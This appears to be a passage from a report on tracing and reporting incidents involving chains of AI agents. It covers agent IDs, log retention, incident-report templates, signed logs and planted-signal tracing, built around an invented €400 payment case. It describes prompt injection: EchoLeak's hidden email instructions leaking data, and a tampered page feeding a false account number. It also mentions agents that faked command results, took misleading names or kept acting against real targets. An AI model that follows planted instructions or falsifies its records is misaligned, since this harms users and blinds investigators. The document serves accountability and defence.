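A task identifier shows which records belong together but not who was behind them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes agent IDs, each of which would identify one "instance" of an agent, meaning a running copy with its own user, history and tools. A separate process, called identity binding, would verify who a person or company is and link that identity to the agent.

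The link need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold the owner's name and release it only when someone had a good reason to ask, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

Chan and colleagues explain why websites' existing ways of recognising visitors aren't enough. A login token works for one service, so it can't link an agent's activity across sites or link a sub-agent to the agent that created it. Internet addresses change, and many users can share one.

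In the Hugging Face investigation, METR might have learned much sooner that "PHASEONE" was an agent if an ID had linked sub-agents to their parents. OpenAI's software would have had to assign that ID, though, because agents can choose misleading names for themselves.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggested that an identifier could link an action to the agent, its user, its developers and its deployer. Recording these parties separately would prevent the confusion between developer and operator that the 2026 "oai" tags allowed.

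Agent IDs need cryptography to prevent forgery, and someone could still steal a genuine one. They could also help attackers find valuable targets. They are of little use until many websites recognise them, and a large company might gain by refusing to recognise its competitors' IDs.

A valid ID also does not mean that an agent is safe. Chan and colleagues give the example of the privacy seals that the company TRUSTe sold to websites. One study found that sites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it, perhaps because untrustworthy sites had more reason to buy it.

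### Which records can explain which causes

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) start from the possible causes of an incident and work out which records would reveal them. They sort causes into system factors (how people built the agent), contextual factors (the situation it was in) and cognitive errors (mistakes in how it handled the task).

| Factors | What they include | Possible example in Marta's payment | Records that help |
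|---|---|---|---|
| System | Training data and feedback, learning methods, standing prompt, surrounding software | The prompt never told the assistant to confirm new payees | Prompts, software logs, documentation, change logs |
| Contextual | The task, tools and information | The altered page | User's request, copies of outside information, tool versions and errors |
| Cognitive | Errors in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | The assistant noticed an unfamiliar account number but went ahead | Reasoning text, responses and actions |

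Reasoning text and the record of the model's actions are the most versatile records because they can help identify all three kinds of factor. A copy of the web page can establish only that the agent received bad information. The word "cognitive" does not imply that agents think like people. Ezell and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what produced its answer.

Reasoning is also easy to lose. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that saved system states are not, in general, enough to reconstruct it reliably. Without the reasoning records, the two Claude models that carried on against real targets at Irregular would have looked alike.

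Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers found in 2025. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public information showed that the software had failed to filter the email and the reply, but not whether the model had mistaken the instructions for the user's own or had recognised them as suspicious and obeyed anyway. Microsoft's fix might work for one of these problems and not the other, so outsiders could not judge how good it was.

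The framework separates what a company should report from what it should keep. A report would contain the exact model and version, basic facts about the tools, and logs with the sensitive parts removed. The company would keep the full inputs and outputs, a history of changes to the system, and the state of each tool before and after the incident, in case investigators asked for them.

These records can expire before anyone notices an incident or learns whose agents caused it. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept records for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its rules. OpenAI took up to 55 days to notice the Medicare break-in, and RubyGems waited 123 days to learn whose agents had flooded it. OpenAI still had the records of its own agents, but if a customer had been running them on a rented model, a 30-day log would have been gone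 by then in both cases.

The EU's AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, which would have been long enough for both. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this may be too short if an attacker gradually plants something in an agent's memory.

### Adding the chain

Ezell and colleagues describe a single agent well but say less about several agents working together. Pustozerova and colleagues drew on 23 experts to list 17 elements for reports on security incidents. Three of their additions matter for chains of agents: what agents read from and wrote to memory, who delegated what to whom, and which messages the agents exchanged.

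Many of the 17 elements come in pairs, one for how the system was supposed to work and one for what it did. A report would list the tools an agent could use and those it used, the planned set of agents and those that took part, and the freedom each agent was supposed to have and the freedom it had in practice. Suppose the payment company's documents say that a person reviews unusual payments, but nobody was on duty the afternoon Marta's payment went through. If the report described only the design, readers would blame the agent for getting past a human check that wasn't in place.

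The delegation record would also show whether an agent acted with a user's own permissions or through a separate account. If the payment agent had used Marta's bank login, the bank's log might show only Marta.

The list includes the authentication tokens that agents use to prove who they are. These need more care than the list suggests, because a log of working tokens would be worth stealing. Recording a fingerprint of each token, from which nobody can recover the original, should usually be enough to match two records.

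The proposal is for attacks on agents, so it suits Marta's tampered page better than the Hugging Face intrusion, in which the agents were the attackers. Pustozerova and colleagues think the same description of the agents could be useful there too. They call the scheme preliminary and haven't settled which elements should be mandatory.

### Forms that treat interaction as optional

The OECD form that Perset and colleagues designed has 29 questions, seven of them mandatory. Question 24, an optional checkbox with room for a short answer, asks whether the incident involved "interaction of multiple AI systems". The names of the systems and of the companies behind them are also optional, so someone could file a complete report on Marta's payment without mentioning that there were two agents.

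Reporters must say how AI was related to the incident, and they can tick several answers, such as "contributing factor" and "failure to act". But the answers aren't tied to particular systems, so unless the reporter explains further in free text, a reader can't tell whether the assistant or the payment agent failed to act.

The form has so few mandatory questions because it is for anyone, including victims who may not know what system harmed them. Perset and colleagues allow other versions of the form to make more questions mandatory. An authority could fix most of the problem, with little added burden, by requiring an answer to question 24, accepting "unknown" as an answer, and repeating the questions about names for each system.

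*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists 17 unsolved problems, including when a repeated failure counts as one incident, how companies should divide the monitoring when the signs are scattered among them, and how much a first report should say about causes. It also reviews the published safety policies of eleven AI developers and finds that only Microsoft's and NVIDIA's explicitly covered downstream attribution.

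Their own template suits chains of agents better than the OECD's. Reporters fill in a block of questions for each system and say whether that system was the main contributor. Each report is an initial, follow-up or final version, and a shared number links the versions. Reporters can mark dates and quantities as known, estimated or unknown.

The template still has two gaps. The block for each system has no field for the operator, so a report on the UK AI Security Institute's tests could leave out the institute. The model's name and version are mandatory, with no "unknown" option, although Sidhu and colleagues say reporters should be able to mark uncertainty. RubyGems could not have completed those fields in May 2026 without guessing.

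### A report on Marta's payment

The following report, like the case, is invented. It concerns one act, the transfer of €400, and uses three grades of confidence. "Confirmed" means records held by two separate parties agree. "Supported" means the finding relies on one party's records. "Undecidable" means the available records aren't enough to settle the question.

The incident report's public summary is a single sentence, because many readers will see nothing else. It reads, "A payment company's AI agent sent €400 to a stranger after another company's AI assistant passed on an account number from a tampered web page."

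| Level and finding | Evidence | Confidence | Rival explanation | Missing records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human or machine:** a program sent the transfer | The agent's call in the payment company's log matches the request in the bank's log | Confirmed | A thief used the agent's credentials, which the matching call makes unlikely | None |
| **Model:** Developer B's model issued the call | The payment company's log | Supported | The company's software switched to a backup model without recording it | Developer B's log, deleted after 30 days |
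| **Operator:** the payment company | Its own statement and the bank's account records | Confirmed | None with any support | None |
| **Step:** the assistant passed on the false number without checking it | The assistant company's log and saved copy of the page; the payment company's log shows the same number arriving | Confirmed that it passed on the number; supported that it made no check | Marta approved the number on her screen | Any record of confirmations |
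| **Answerability:** not settled | The assistant company promised to confirm new payees; Marta says that it never asked her | Undecidable | The payment company had also agreed to check new payees | Any record of confirmations; the contract between the two companies |

A second table would cover the assistant's reading of the web page, listing Developer A as the model's developer and the assistant company as the operator. The report would also list the unknown thief who altered the page, who might otherwise be overlooked in a dispute between the two companies.

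| Version | New evidence | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1, initial, day 2 | The bank's log | Named the payment company as operator. Marked the model unknown and suggested that the payment agent had picked the wrong account |
| 2, follow-up, day 9 | The payment company's log | Named Developer B's model. Withdrew the suggestion about the payment agent, because the false number was already in the assistant's message |
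| 3, final, day 41 | The assistant company's log and its copy of the page | Identified the assistant's step. Marked answerability undecidable |

The first version contained a wrong guess. The version history makes it possible to find and correct any news story or database entry that repeated the guess. It also shows a mistake by the investigators, who knew on day 9 that Developer B's model was involved but didn't ask for its log until day 35. Investigators should send a request to preserve records on the day a company's name first appears.

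### Objections

Keeping detailed logs creates privacy risks for people who never have an incident. Marta's log contains her bank details and her roofer's name, and an identifier that follows her across companies could reveal much of her life. Using a new random number for each task would limit this tracking. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) suggests removing sensitive content, setting time limits, or keeping only a summary of where information came from. Each of these can destroy evidence. For example, if a company removes account numbers from its logs, nobody can trace the false one. Sidhu and colleagues add that people can sometimes be identified from data a company believed it had anonymised.

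Companies also worry about trade secrets. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that somebody could attack a competitor's system to force the competitor to publish a revealing report. They propose separating what a company logs from what it discloses. Investigators can read the sensitive parts on the company's premises, as METR did at OpenAI within limits the company set. An authority with legal power to inspect the records would be a better judge of what needs to stay secret.

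Storage is a stronger objection to keeping full logs than to passing on identifiers. A traceparent header is 55 characters long, while copies of every page an agent reads can take up a lot of space. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where an incident is more likely or would do more harm, such as when an agent can spend money. Poor records also create extra work, as OpenAI found when it had to search for its agents' past activity. If the agents' web requests had included identifiers, affected sites might have been able to point OpenAI to the right records, though agents that write their own code could leave the identifiers out.

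#### False records and missing names

A digital signature can show who wrote a log entry and reveal later changes to it. If each entry also contains a fingerprint of the one before, deleting an entry leaves a visible break. Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations could combine such logs with a shared identity system, so that auditors can follow a task across companies without a central log.

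A signed log can still contain false entries. Some agents in the Hugging Face attack faked the results of commands, and signing their logs would have preserved the fake results. Logs are more reliable if the software around the agent writes them, and if the companies on both sides of a handoff sign what they sent and received. If the assistant company's record shows one account number and the payment company's shows another, the investigator knows where to look. The two companies could still agree to falsify their records, but they would need a reason to protect each other.

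Many agents will have no identifier, or a false one, like the agents on Tencent's cloud that called themselves Claude. Chocron and colleagues have a method for these cases that needs no help from the operator:

1. An authorised body, such as a police force, places a distinctive signal where the agent will read it. An unusual reference code is enough if the operator isn't trying to hide.
2. The body notes when the agent read it and sends the signal and a narrow time window to the company that hosts the model.
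3. The host searches its logs for the signal and finds the account behind the session.

An operator who wants to hide could filter out odd codes. The signal for such cases combines features that the agent needs for its task, such as a web page's subject and layout, so removing it would make the agent perform worse. In experiments with real agents, the simple codes worked almost perfectly when nobody tried to evade them, and the subtler signals still worked despite attempts to disguise them.

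The method wouldn't have helped Marta, because the payment had gone through before anyone knew there was a problem. It suits agents that keep coming back, as the agents on the German wiki did for weeks. It also requires the host to keep logs and search them honestly. In the largest cases of 2026, OpenAI was both the host and the operator, so the method would have relied on the company under suspicion. The method can't trace agents whose operators run the model on their own computers.

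Chan and colleagues suggest relying more on reports from the people and systems that deal with those agents, but they acknowledge that an anonymous agent may leave little worth reporting. A bank could refuse requests from agents without a verified owner, but a public website that did the same might also shut out harmless software and human visitors.

#### The risk of speaking early

A company that reports early may be wrong, and its report may later be used in a lawsuit. Staged reports reduce the risk from errors because everyone can see that the initial version is provisional. They reduce the legal risk only if the law or the courts treat honest early mistakes leniently.

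Pustozerova and colleagues cite European aviation law, which requires people to report certain events, removes names from the reports, and protects those who file them from punishment for honest mistakes. This is good evidence that mandatory reporting and protection for reporters can coexist. The approach may not transfer completely, because a pilot who reports a mistake is in a different position from a company that wants to avoid paying for one. Protection should therefore cover the act of reporting without limiting the victim's claim.

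Early reports can also harm organisations that did nothing wrong. An initial report that named Anthropic because an agent called itself Claude would have been worse than one that left the name blank. The affected organisation needs a prompt warning, the times, and any technical details that help it protect itself, but a guess about the model can wait until version 2 of the report.

### What has been tried

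| Proposal | Status |
|---|---|
| Trace headers | An established web standard, though agents and companies must still pass them on |
| OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents | Published, but still marked "Development" |
| A2A | Version 1.0.0 published |
| Task and parent identifiers among agents | Working in at least one multi-agent system, without model identifiers |
| Planted signals | Tested in experiments with real agents |
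| Outside investigators with access to private logs | METR did this at OpenAI, within limits the company set |
| Ezell and colleagues' framework | A proposal, which they applied to EchoLeak using public information |
| OECD form | Published in 2025 for countries to test and adopt |
| Agent IDs with verified owners | Mostly on paper, although logins and web certificates do parts of the job |
| Pustozerova and colleagues' 17 elements | On paper |
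| Sidhu and colleagues' template | On paper |
| Signed logs combined across companies | On paper for agents |
| Protection for people who report | European law for aviation, but only a suggestion for AI agents |

The proposals that people have tried mostly work inside one company or between two cooperating ones. In a harder but fairly cheap test, an assistant company, a payment company and a bank could deliberately send one cent to the wrong account, without warning the staff who handle complaints, and time how long the bank takes to find out which company supplied the account number. They could then repeat the test with one company refusing to answer.
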